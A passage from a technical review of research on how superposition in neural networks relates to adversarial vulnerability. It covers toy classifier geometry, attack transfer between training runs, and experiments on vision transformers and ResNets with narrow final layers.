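|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Robust accuracy falls at every step in all four columns, but some of the values differ considerably. The replicators attribute their higher figures at m = 2 to longer training, and their lower ones at m = 5 to a stronger attack with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts. The paper describes these attack settings, but the replicators found that the released code lacked them. Since the replicators changed both the training and the attack, their table doesn't show how much each change contributed.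 Running the original attack on the longer-trained networks would separate the two effects.

The weaker attack matters most for ten classes in five dimensions, where robust accuracy was 97.0% with the released code, 87.2% in the paper and 70.5% in the replication. With the released code, robust accuracy was also higher for ten classes than for five (95.0%), so the steady decline at m = 5 depends on an adequate search for attacks.

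Adding classes while holding m fixed changes more than overlap. It also gives the attacker more wrong answers to aim at and more inputs to change, increases the number of active inputs per example at a fixed sparsity, and leaves each class a smaller share of the same capacity. The control shows that a narrow layer isn't fragile in itself, since two dimensions are enough for robustness when there are only two classes, but it doesn't separate the effect of overlap from these other changes.

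### Extra dimensions at the same ratio

Stevinson and colleagues also state that extra width improves robustness when n/m stays the same. This holds in three of the four rows of their table, but at n/m = 1, robust accuracy is lower with five dimensions than with two. In the replication, the wider networks do worse at n/m = 1 and 2, equally well at 3, and better at 4.

The geometry gives a reason to expect an uneven benefit. Suppose the class directions have length 1 and form a tight frame, and an input contains evidence v for class a and nothing else. An attacker who may also use negative inputs can make the network rank class b above a with a budget of

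v √( (1 − w_a·w_b) m / (2n) )

At a fixed n/m, only the overlap between the two classes matters. At n/m = 2, the directions can form antipodal pairs in either two or five dimensions, so the classes easiest to confuse are at right angles and the extra dimensions don't make the attack harder. At n/m = 3, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.5 when six share a plane, but 15 directions in five dimensions can keep every overlap at 0.2 or below. This raises the budget the attacker needs from about 0.29v to 0.37v.

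However, the wider network has more classes, so more inputs are active at the same sparsity. Their combined interference can reduce the margin before any attack, which works against the benefit of the extra room between features.

### One class at right angles to the others

The third control compares classes within a single network, which keeps n, m and the training fixed. Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others, and an attack between two of the other classes did not perturb that class's inputs. Limited capacity in general does not explain why an attack would leave one particular class's inputs unchanged.

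However, the formula for the best perturbation already predicts this result, and the control concerns how the attack distributes its perturbation, not how often it succeeds.

A class at right angles to all the others is still vulnerable, because an attacker can exploit the overlaps among the other classes to raise one of their readouts. Suppose a network has three dimensions and seven classes, with class 1 alone in one dimension and the other six spread evenly around a circle in the remaining two. An input has evidence of 0.5 for class 1. By changing the inputs for all seven classes, an attacker can make the readouts of classes 1 and 2 equal with a budget of 0.25. The true evidence is then 0.375 for class 1 and 0.125 for class 2.

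### Success rates for individual pairs of classes

The replicators tested attack success more directly by running targeted attacks between every ordered pair of classes. They found that the success rate rose with the interference between the two classes. Every pair in a network shares the same width, number of classes and training, so a general shortage of capacity cannot explain why some pairs are easier to attack than others.

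When the toy classifier's inputs are independent, some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others because of where training happened to put the class directions. The data don't make any pair more alike than another. In many other classifiers, pairs such as cats and dogs are easy to confuse because the classes themselves are similar.

The formula for the smallest budget predicts the same trend. In the idealized network with seven classes in two dimensions, an attack on an input with evidence of 0.5 needs a budget of 0.116 to rank a neighbouring class above the true one, 0.209 for the next class along, and 0.261 for one of the farthest. A targeted attack may need even more because, as Stevinson and colleagues note, the target must also beat any class between it and the true class.

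### Capacity without overlap, and overlap without vulnerability

A network with just as little capacity as one in superposition could avoid this vulnerability by ignoring some classes. Suppose a network has two dimensions for eight classes. If it stored two classes at right angles and gave the other six a readout of zero, it would classify only about a quarter of inputs correctly. But no attack would succeed on an input that it classified correctly from positive evidence, because only the evidence for the two stored classes would affect the readouts, and it would affect them correctly.

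In a classifier, however, overlap alone does not create the vulnerability. Three classes in two dimensions can form a triangle in which every pair overlaps by −0.5. Raising the evidence for the third class then lowers the readouts of the first two equally, so their order stays the same. The network therefore ranks all three classes correctly on every input. The same arrangement is vulnerable in the autoencoder, where the values of the readouts matter as well as their order.

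The attack needs unequal overlaps, which are unavoidable when a network represents n classes in fewer than n − 1 dimensions. To rank every input correctly, a linear classifier must make the difference between any two classes' readouts proportional to the difference in their evidence, with the same constant for all pairs. This requires at least n − 1 dimensions. With fewer, the network ranks some close cases wrongly, and an attacker can move nearby inputs into them.

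The published controls on robust accuracy skip from n/m = 1 to n/m = 2, so they miss the case of one extra class. Testing three classes in two dimensions would be an easy way to distinguish interference from crowding in general. The calculation predicts almost no successful attacks, whereas an explanation based only on n/m predicts a robust accuracy between those for two and four classes.

The effects of superposition and limited capacity are harder to separate in image classifiers, because narrowing a layer can also reduce clean accuracy. The narrowest ten-class networks in Second Look Research's *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability*, a set of replicated image models, reached only 54% clean accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues use corrupted images to look for a general loss of capacity in their own models.

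### Sufficient and necessary causes

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough by itself to cause adversarial vulnerability, but that vulnerability can also occur without it. The controls support the first claim for linear toy classifiers with enough classes, except when the overlaps are equal.

The classifier controls cannot show that superposition is necessary for the vulnerability. The n = m result shows that removing superposition makes this network robust, but the true class in this task depends only on sums that the network can represent exactly. Other networks on other tasks can fail in other ways, as Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s, described earlier, does.

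The first version of the paper by Stevinson and colleagues proposes another counterexample. They trained a network to add two whole numbers modulo P, which is like adding hours on a clock with P hours. The network receives each number as a list of P entries, with one 1 and the rest 0s, and converts it into sines and cosines at a few frequencies. The directions for these sines and cosines are at right angles to each other, but the network is still vulnerable.

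PGD attacks the model by adding small waves to the first list at the same frequencies as the model's sines and cosines, which corrupts them. For the sum 0 + 0, Stevinson and colleagues constructed such an attack by hand with an L2 length of 0.22, compared with 0.17 for PGD and 0.97 for changing a single entry. Training with guarantees against small perturbations raised robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.005 from 0% to 85%, but larger attacks still worked through the same frequencies.

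Whether this network is free of superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If the features are the sines and cosines, their directions don't overlap. But if each of the P possible numbers is a feature, the network stores them all in the few dimensions the frequencies use, so their directions must overlap. The wave attack works by activating many of those numbers slightly, much like the attacks on the toy autoencoder. The handwritten-digit classifier is therefore a clearer example of vulnerability without superposition.

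Elhage and colleagues acknowledge compelling explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition, but they find it interesting how much a strong superposition account could predict. Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial examples at least partly to superposition. Shi and colleagues consider the link well supported in controlled examples but unresolved for deep networks in general.

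Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase the effective number of features while improving robustness, and they regard this as contradicting the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. This is evidence against the idea that vulnerability always rises with the amount of superposition. It doesn't contradict the claim that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability in the toy classifier, where the controls keep the training method the same and change the number of classes or dimensions.

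## How the arrangement of features decides which attacks work and transfer

Two networks with the same n and m can be vulnerable to different attacks. The ratio n/m sets a minimum for the total squared overlap, but it doesn't determine which classes overlap or with what sign, and the attacker's best perturbation depends on both.

### Two networks in the same plane

Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with two toy classifiers, each with three classes in two dimensions. In both, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). In model A, the third direction lies halfway between the other two, at w₃ = (1, 1)/√2. In model B, w₃ = (1, −1)/√2.

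The formula for an attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the input of class 3 in proportion to w₃·(w₂ − w₁):

Model A: (1, 1)·(−1, 1)/√2 = 0

Model B: (1, −1)·(−1, 1)/√2 = −√2

The attacker leaves class 3 unchanged in model A, but in model B changes it more than either of the classes whose order the attacker is trying to reverse. The coefficients for class 3 come from Stevinson and colleagues, and the other entries in the table follow by simple calculation.

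| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| n/m | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Overlap of classes 1 and 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Overlap of classes 2 and 3 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Best changes to classes 1, 2 and 3 | −1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, −1.41 |
| Change in the margin per unit of L2 budget | 1.41 | 2 |

In model A, the margin z₂ − z₁ is x₂ − x₁, so the network always ranks classes 1 and 2 correctly and no attack can make it confuse them. In model B, the margin is x₂ − x₁ − √2x₃, so evidence for class 3 lowers class 2's score relative to class 1's. Suppose an input has evidence v for class 2 only. With a budget just above v/2, an attacker can make model B predict class 1, even though the perturbed input still has the most evidence for class 2 (about 0.75v, compared with 0.35v for class 3 and 0.25v for class 1).

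Model A has other weak points. If the input has evidence v for class 1 only, a perturbation of size about 0.36v is enough to make the network predict class 3, mostly by raising the evidence for class 2. In model B, evidence for class 2 counts against class 3, so the same perturbation increases class 1's lead over class 3 from 0.29v to 0.44v.

### Explanations from low-rank weights

A layer with fewer dimensions than classes has low-rank weights, which other researchers had already linked to adversarial vulnerability. They study a weight matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its input along different directions. In *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) trained a small image classifier with three low-rank methods. The condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, grew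 drastically in these networks but only moderately in the full-rank one. The researchers argue that some singular values become very large to make up for the missing parameters, so they keep all singular values within a narrow band.

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) give a related explanation in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. When a few singular values dominate, an attacker can align the perturbation with the direction that is stretched most and move the hidden layer much further than the perturbation's size would suggest. They use this effect to bound the whole network's sensitivity.

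Singular values measure how far an attacker can move the hidden layer. In a tight frame they all equal √(n/m), the amplification calculated earlier for the linear network. Because they are equal, the condition number is 1, the best possible value. Poor conditioning therefore can't explain why a network with five or seven classes spread evenly around a circle is vulnerable, and equalizing its singular values would change nothing because they are already equal.

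Models A and B also have the same singular values, √2 and 1, but the stronger stretch is along (1, 1) in model A and along (1, −1) in model B. Moving the hidden layer along (1, 1) raises the readouts of classes 1 and 2 equally, which doesn't change their order, while moving it along (1, −1) raises one readout and lowers the other.

Stevinson and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the Barsbey paper, present their account as a refinement of the low-rank view, which seems a fair description. Their example rules out any explanation based only on rank, the subspace or the singular values, but not an analysis that also tracks which inputs and readouts the stretched directions affect, because such an analysis already includes the overlaps.

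### Rotated networks share every attack

Some differences between networks have no effect on attacks. Suppose a second classifier has the same directions as the first, all rotated or reflected together by an orthogonal matrix Q, for which QᵀQ is the identity. Its encoder is QE and its readout directions are Qw_c. The best perturbation from class a to class b is then proportional to

(QE)ᵀ(Qw_b − Qw_a) = EᵀQᵀQ(w_b − w_a) = Eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

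Stevinson and colleagues give this proof. As in the autoencoder, the rotation leaves every readout unchanged, so any input perturbation that fools one network also fools the other.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove a more general version, in which the second network may transform the hidden layer by any invertible matrix, provided its readout undoes the transformation. For example, it could double one hidden coordinate and halve the corresponding readout weights. This changes the overlaps between encoder directions without changing any attack, so in general the attacks depend on the products of readout and encoder directions. In the toy classifier, the readout and encoder directions nearly coincide, and the only invertible transformations that keep them equal are rotations and reflections.

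An attacker who perturbs the hidden layer directly has no such guarantee. Gupta and colleagues show that if the second network is a randomly rotated copy of the first, a perturbation designed for the first network's hidden layer is as likely to help the second as to harm it. The typical size of the effect shrinks as 1/√m.

Separately trained networks start from different random weights, and the toy task doesn't favour any orientation of the hidden layer, so their individual neurons may look unrelated. Shi and colleagues note that a rotation can make a neuron respond to several features while the feature directions stay at right angles. The rotation result predicts that attacks on one network will work on the other despite these differences, if the data lead both networks to the same overlaps.

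For an attack to transfer, the networks must learn the same shape and give each class the same place in it. Seven classes can be spread evenly around a circle in 360 orders, not counting rotations and reflections, all with the same n/m and the same singular values. In the earlier example with seven classes, a budget of 0.12 was enough to change the prediction from class 1 to class 2 for an input with evidence of 0.5 for class 1. In a network whose directions follow the order 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 4, 6 around the circle, the contributions of the same perturbation cancel exactly, so the hidden layer doesn't change. Class 1 keeps its readout of 0.5, and the next-highest readouts stay at 0.31.

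### Correlated data and transfer between training runs

Stevinson and colleagues tested the prediction by changing how often the classes' inputs are active together:

- In the uncorrelated regime, each input is active or inactive independently of the others.
- In the paired regime, each input of one class has a partner in another class, and the two become active together.
- In the global regime, each example has a random phase φ, and an input of class c is active with probability p + A cos(φ + 2πc/n). Classes with neighbouring numbers are therefore often active together, and the last class neighbours the first.

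They trained ten networks from different random seeds in each regime and compared all 45 pairs. For each network, they listed the cosine similarity between every two class directions. The geometric similarity of two networks is the correlation between their lists. Rotating either network doesn't change it. To measure transfer, they generated attacks on one network of a pair and tried them on the other.

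| Regime | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 30 in 10 | 90 in 30 | Transfer, two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 ± 0.15 | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.17 ± 0.01 | 5% ± 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 ± 0.07 | 0.26 ± 0.07 | 0.25 ± 0.01 | 33% ± 18% |
| Global | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 98% ± 11% |

Transfer rises with geometric similarity, as the rotation result predicts. In the paired regime, the data fix the angle between partners but leave the rest of the arrangement to chance, and both similarity and transfer are intermediate. The global regime's circular pattern fits naturally into two dimensions, which may be why similarity is highest in that regime. Its transfer rate has a large spread for an average so close to 100%, which suggests that attacks transferred almost perfectly between most pairs of networks but poorly between one or two.

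The first version of the paper used 25 pairs of seeds and seven classes in two dimensions. Transfer was close to the later figures in the global regime (94% ± 12%) and the paired regime (32% ± 20%), but not in the uncorrelated regime (18% ± 9%). The replicators also found that similarity and transfer both increase with correlation. Their values for the paired and global regimes differ from the paper's, which they attribute to different parameter choices. The order of the regimes is therefore better established than the exact percentages.

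The significance tests understate the uncertainty because they treat the 45 pairs of networks as independent, even though each network belongs to nine of them. This hardly matters for the global regime, where the difference is huge, but it could matter for the smaller gap between paired and uncorrelated networks.

The similarity of 0.17 between uncorrelated networks is odd. If each network placed its classes without regard to their labels, the average should be zero, whatever shape the networks learned. With 90 classes, chance variation is far too small to explain the difference. Shared training examples or related starting weights might explain it.

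The experiment also changes more than the arrangement of features. In the global regime, neighbouring classes are often active together, so the runner-up probably scores nearly as high as the true class on many inputs. A perturbation might then fool the second network even if it is poorly matched to that network. Researchers could check this by shuffling the class labels of each perturbation before testing it on the second network. If shared geometry explains the transfer, few shuffled attacks should succeed.

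### Whether correlated features separate or merge

Attacks transfer between models as long as separate training runs produce the same overlaps between features. Image classifiers trained from different seeds also tend to develop the same overlaps. Researchers disagree about which overlaps correlated data produces, and those overlaps affect what an attacker can do.

Stevinson and colleagues propose that training avoids interference between features that are often active together, because overlap between them would cause errors on many inputs. In their paired regime, partner features end up at right angles. Conversely, Elhage and colleagues observed that features that rarely occur together in the autoencoder tend to share one of the small groups, such as an antipodal pair, when the network has to use superposition.

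If training works this way, the overlaps fall mainly between features that rarely occur together in the training data. Ordinary inputs therefore rarely cause interference between them, but an attacker can activate those features together. In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley found that feature combinations unlike those in the training data can add up in the direction of a chosen target feature. An attacker who knew which features rarely occur together could guess some of the overlaps without seeing the model's weights.

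The replicators observed the opposite arrangement in narrow layers. They varied the probability that a class becomes active when its partner does, at several layer widths. When the layer had spare dimensions, partners stayed close to right angles or farther apart, however high the probability. In a layer that was too narrow, raising the probability pulled partners together until the pairs had merged into roughly three directions. Elhage and colleagues had also seen correlated features merge in some cases.

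When six classes in two dimensions merge in pairs into three directions 120 degrees apart, the network can't distinguish the two classes in a pair, so it has to guess between them even without an attack. But attacks between different pairs become harder. On an input with evidence v for one class, the attacker needs a budget of v/2, compared with 0.29v when the six directions are spread evenly around the circle. The best attack raises both classes in another pair to v/4, because the network adds their evidence as if they were one class.

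The first version of the paper by Stevinson and colleagues reports clean accuracy above 95% for all the networks in the transfer experiment, which is hard to reconcile with complete merging. A network that had merged paired features couldn't reliably classify inputs in which both were active, and in the paired regime most inputs are like this. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since the replicators saw both separation and merging in their own networks, depending on the width and the strength of the coupling.

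### Interference that helps reconstruction

Prieto and colleagues describe a third possibility, in which correlated features overlap but remain distinguishable, as in their circle of 12 features. They also trained the autoencoder on Wikipedia text, with each input recording which of the 10,000 most frequent words appear in a passage. In their network, "December" adds to the readout of "Christmas" when both words are present, but when all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel. The network barely reconstructs "Beatles" when the word appears alone, but the surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contain the word.

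They attribute the merging that Elhage and colleagues saw to the structure of the data. When features are correlated only in pairs, no small set of shared patterns accounts for most of the variation. A linear compression then keeps what the features in each pair have in common and loses the difference between them. Words follow broader patterns, so a layer can keep these patterns and still distinguish individual words.

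The mathematics is simplest when the data lie entirely within m dimensions. The overlap matrix of the best linear autoencoder is then a projection P, which leaves every such input unchanged. Prieto and colleagues show that the interference at feature i equals

(1 − Pᵢᵢ) xᵢ

The feature's own direction supplies only the fraction Pᵢᵢ of its value, and the other features supply the rest.

This arrangement amplifies small perturbations less than a tight frame of unit directions does. Because P² = P, row i of the overlap matrix has length √Pᵢᵢ, which is at most 1. For 12 features spread evenly around a circle in two dimensions, Pᵢᵢ is 1/6 and the best L2 attack on one readout has a gain of 0.41, compared with 2.45 for 12 unit directions. Both networks have six features per dimension, so n/m alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a network is.

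However, an attacker can also exploit the network's reliance on context. In the same example, removing a feature from the input without changing the others lowers its readout by only a sixth, so the readout keeps most of its value even though the feature is gone. An attacker can also raise the readout of an absent feature by adding the features that usually accompany it. Prieto and colleagues found that the ReLU and a negative bias suppress such false positives when the context occurs naturally without the word. They also note that interference matches the signal less well when the correlations differ from those in training, and an attacker can choose inputs where they do. Attacking these autoencoders would show how much protection remains against such inputs.

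The lower gain also applies to only some of the features. In a network with 800 hidden dimensions, Prieto and colleagues tested which words a linear decoder could recover, counting a word as recovered if the decoder explained at least half of its variance. The decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder, so the network still depends on filtering out interference for those words. The attacks on the standard toy models therefore remain the better guide to their vulnerability.

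## Tests with features learned from images

In the toy models, researchers choose the features and the network only has to arrange them. A network trained on images must learn its features from pixels, and many layers may separate the attacker's change from the features it disturbs. Wilkinson and Anley studied a small network that learns its own features, in work for the security company NCC Group. Their undated paper is a preliminary report from 2025 or later, since it cites research from 2025 and still contains drafting notes.

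### A mixture of a 3 and a 0

The network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. Its first layer computes up to 128 features from the pixels, and a penalty during training pushes it to use only a few at a time. The network then splits into two branches. One passes the features straight to a final layer that predicts the digit. The other compresses them into two dimensions, recovers them in the same way as the toy autoencoder, and passes them to the same final layer. Training reduced the classification errors of both branches.

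The network used nearly 40 of its 128 features. Forcing them through two dimensions lowered accuracy on ordinary images only slightly, from 95.81% to 94.34%. Most features respond mainly to one digit, and features for the same digit point in similar directions, so the two-dimensional layer mostly has to separate ten digits rather than 40 features.

In this layer, the directions for 5 lie between those for 3 and those for 0. Wilkinson and Anley took the images that most strongly activate one feature for 3 and one feature for 0, and added them together. The two features' directions summed to one that pointed towards 5. The compressed branch recovered four features for 5 that the combined image had not activated, and it confidently predicted a 5. The uncompressed branch gave no digit a strong score and ranked 3 highest. The researchers then drew a mixture of a 3 and a 0 by hand in only black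 and white pixels, and the compressed branch again predicted a 5.

Both branches receive the same features and use the same final layer, so only the compression can explain why one of them predicts a 5. However, the evidence consists of two images built from the same pair of digits, with no success rate for other mixtures.

This change to the image has no perturbation budget and is large enough for anyone to see. The result is no longer clearly a 3 or a 0, so the attack has no correct label to preserve. Wilkinson and Anley do not claim to explain ordinary adversarial perturbations, but their attack uses the same geometry. In the earlier example with seven classes around a circle, adding evidence of 0.22 for class 3 to an input with 0.5 for class 1 is enough to make the network predict class 2, which lies between them. The best attack needed a budget of 0.116. The calculations in this section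 are elementary and are not published findings, except where a source is named.

### Overlaps in wider layers

A mixing attack is practical only if a few features overlap strongly with the target, and wider layers have more room to keep features apart. Wilkinson and Anley therefore trained toy autoencoders with up to about 1,000 hidden dimensions. For each feature, they measured its largest positive overlap with any other feature as an angle, where 0° means the two directions are at right angles. The average angle fell to about 8° (an overlap of 0.14) as the layers widened, then rose to about 12° (an overlap of 0.21) somewhere between 256 and 512 dimensions.

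The researchers cannot explain the rise, but they speculate that the networks switch to a different way of packing features. Crowding alone does not require the rise, because the average angle would be about 9° if all 4,628 inputs of the 512-dimensional network had random directions. Incomplete training of the larger networks is another possible cause.

Wilkinson and Anley list sparsity among the factors they varied, but in this experiment every feature was active with probability 1/20. They did vary correlation, in a network with three features and two dimensions. When all three features were independent, two formed an antipodal pair and the third lay at right angles to both. As the paired features were made more likely to occur together, they moved next to each other, at first nearly at right angles. When they always occurred together, the network kept the third feature at right angles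 to their average, so both overlapped with the third. Wilkinson and Anley infer that features from unrelated groups may overlap more than independent features would, but a test with three features is weak evidence for this.

They also measured overlaps in Gemma Scope, a published set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 language models. In one autoencoder with about 65,000 features, a feature's highest cosine similarity with any other feature averaged 0.49, and its 27th highest averaged 0.25. They conclude that any four of a feature's 27 strongest neighbours could together make it appear present, because 4 × 0.25 = 1. This assumes that an attacker can activate all four at full strength. The researchers acknowledge that some of the overlaps may reflect related meanings instead of crowding. They did not attack the language model itself.

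### Image classifiers with a narrow final layer

Stevinson and colleagues looked for the effects of interference in ordinary small attacks on trained image classifiers. They mainly used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them through a stack of layers, with 12 layers. They inserted a linear layer with m dimensions just before the readout. The readouts z_c = w_c·h work as in the toy classifier, but the hidden layer h now depends on the image through many nonlinear steps. They treat the classes as features, so they can calculate the overlaps directly from the weights.

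For each successful attack from the true class a to a wrong class b, they calculated two lists with one number per class. The input-space profile estimates how much the perturbation δ changes each readout, using the gradient of that readout with respect to the image:

a_c = (∂z_c/∂x)·δ

The latent profile contains the changes that the overlaps predict if the attack moves the hidden layer straight along w_b − w_a:

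r_c = w_c·(w_b − w_a)

The researchers then calculated the correlation between the two lists, leaving out a and b because any successful attack is likely to raise b relative to a. In one example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the readout for horse and raised the one for ship, as expected from the overlaps.

The table below gives the average correlation for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 2 levels out of 255. Mean overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of readout directions.

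| m/n | CIFAR-10: m | Correlation | Mean overlap | CIFAR-100: m | Correlation | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 20 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 30 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

The correlation also fell as width increased on two other sets of photographs, from 0.83 to 0.18 on STL-10 and from 0.52 to 0.33 on Tiny ImageNet. With a budget four times as large, the decline on CIFAR-10 was smaller, from 0.78 to 0.30.

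### What the correlation measures

To a first approximation, the perturbation moves the hidden layer by some amount Δh, and a_c equals w_c·Δh. The correlation therefore shows how closely Δh agrees with w_b − w_a, as measured by the readouts of the other classes. PGD tends to produce this agreement even without overlap, as the toy classifier showed. For one gradient step towards class b under an L2 budget,

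Δh ∝ JJᵀ(w_b − w_a)

where J contains the derivatives of the hidden layer with respect to the pixels. If the earlier layers respond about equally in every hidden direction, JJᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the two profiles match. A high correlation shows that this simple picture survives 12 nonlinear layers reasonably well, which was not obvious in advance. It does not show that interference makes the attack succeed.

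A narrow layer also raises the correlation expected by chance. If the readout directions are spread evenly and the hidden layer moves in a random direction that happens to favour b over a, the average correlation would be roughly 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.18 in 20. By this standard, the 0.61 for CIFAR-100 with 20 dimensions is stronger evidence than the 0.89 for CIFAR-10 with two. Stevinson and colleagues could establish the chance level by shuffling the class labels in the latent profile, or by applying perturbations that cause the same error without following the gradient.

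The correlation for CIFAR-10 with ten dimensions is low for a different reason. When ten directions all overlap equally, as they can in nine or more dimensions, the mean overlap is 0.11, very close to the measured 0.12. Each of the other classes then overlaps about equally with a and b, so its predicted change is almost zero, which leaves little for the correlation to detect. Stevinson and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that attacks affect unrelated classes less when there is less interference. That may well be true, but a correlation ignores the size of the changes, so to show it they would need to report the average size of a_c for the unrelated classes.

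### Other architectures, weight decay and pretraining

The accuracy of the vision transformers for CIFAR-10 fell from 89% to 59% with the narrowest layers, which could have affected the correlation. Stevinson and colleagues therefore repeated the measurements with two other architectures: ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy, m = 2 | Clean accuracy, m = 10 | Correlation, m = 2 | Correlation, m = 10 |
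|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 58.7% | 89.3% | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 97.2% | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.7% | 91.5% | 0.70 | 0.15 |

ResNet-50 is the most useful check because its accuracy hardly changes with width. On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.15 while accuracy stayed at about 83% at every width, so lost accuracy can't explain the trend.

A classifier can also use only a few of the dimensions available in a layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 without the narrow layer, leaving 384 dimensions for ten classes. They estimated the effective dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the hidden layer. As they increased the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, from 0.1 to 2.0, the effective dimension fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14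 to 0.79.

They suggest that standard regularization may create adversarial vulnerability in this way. They measured the correlation between the profiles but do not report robust accuracy for these networks. The effective dimension also doesn't fully explain the change. The sharpest rise, from 0.40 to 0.68, came when the effective dimension fell from ten to nine, although nine dimensions are still enough for ten classes to overlap equally.

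Vision transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 share overlaps between classes across random seeds, such as the closeness of cats to dogs. These overlaps also depend on how well the network can tell the classes apart. Stevinson and colleagues took a transformer pretrained on more than 14 million images, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and added the narrow layer. Accuracy was close to 100%, and the class directions were about equally spaced, but their order differed for each seed. The researchers attribute the shared arrangement in the networks trained only on CIFAR-10 to the classes that those networks confuse, and a nearly perfect classifier rarely confuses classes.

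The pretrained network still has overlapping class directions, so an attacker who knows its weights could try to exploit them. But attacks should transfer poorly between networks that arrange the classes in different orders. Attacking several of these fine-tuned networks would test this prediction directly, since Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer only in the toy classifier.

### Corrupted images and attacked images

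To test whether lost capacity explains the vulnerability of these image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues measured the CIFAR-10 transformers' accuracy on images with common corruptions such as blur, noise and simulated weather. They compared it with the transformers' accuracy under PGD, again with a budget of 2/255.

| m | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
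|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

From the narrowest layer to the widest, accuracy on corrupted images rises by 27 percentage points, along with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack stays between 11.5% and 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues argue that if vulnerability resulted only from lost capacity, accuracy on corrupted images and accuracy under attack would change together. Shi and colleagues agree that the different trends help distinguish adversarial vulnerability from a general loss of predictive ability.

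The same numbers fit poorly with an explanation based on interference in the final layer. Mean overlap falls from 0.61 to 0.12 between the narrowest and widest layers, yet accuracy under attack rises by only 2.3 points. With ten dimensions, the ten classes appear to overlap about equally, and no attack succeeds against a linear toy classifier with equal overlaps. But PGD still succeeds against these transformers on most images, so it must exploit something other than unequal overlaps between the class directions.

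The attack changes the prediction for about 80% of the images that the narrowest network classifies correctly and about 85% of those that the widest classifies correctly. By this measure, the widest network is slightly more vulnerable, even though it has the least interference in its final layer. On corrupted images, the networks keep 85% to 87% of their clean accuracy at every width. Relative to clean accuracy, then, neither kind of fragility changes much with width, and the contrast between the two measures comes mainly from changes in clean accuracy.

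The perturbation budget may be too large to reveal an effect of width. When an attack succeeds on at least 80% of correctly classified images in every network, it can hide real differences in robustness. Stevinson and colleagues could look for these differences by repeating the test at much smaller budgets or by measuring the smallest successful perturbation for each image. ResNet-50 would be a better network for this test because its clean accuracy is nearly constant.

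Superposition in earlier layers could also explain the results. Widening the final layer leaves the other layers unchanged, so an attack could still exploit superposition there. Stevinson and colleagues say that attacks find the weakness that takes the smallest perturbation, and that superposition may matter most where capacity is limited. This explanation would reconcile the results with a broader superposition account, but the experiment provides no evidence for it because they did not measure the features in those earlier layers.

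### Do errors compound across layers?

Gorton and Lewis propose that an attacker can exploit superposition at every layer. A perturbation activates some unwanted features in the first layer, and these become part of the input to the second. The attacker chooses the perturbation so that these features interfere there too. Small errors could then grow into a large one by the end of the network.

Gorton and Lewis argue for this compounding but do not measure it, even in a toy model. In a linear network, the error can grow by at most the product of the layers' largest gains. An attacker reaches that limit only if the error leaving each layer is in the direction that the next layer amplifies most. ReLUs and biases can also remove small errors, as they do in the toy autoencoder. Compounding is therefore plausible, but superposition in every layer does not guarantee it.

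Their indirect evidence comes from ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate which features are active at successive stages, and counted them on 100,000 images per condition. PGD was compared with the single-step sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. A plotting error in the original paper exaggerated the effect of the attacks, and Gorton and Lewis corrected it on 15 September 2025. Their corrected averages are:

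| Stage of the network | Clean images | Single-step attack | PGD | Increase under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.1 times |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.3 times |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.2 times |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.4 times |
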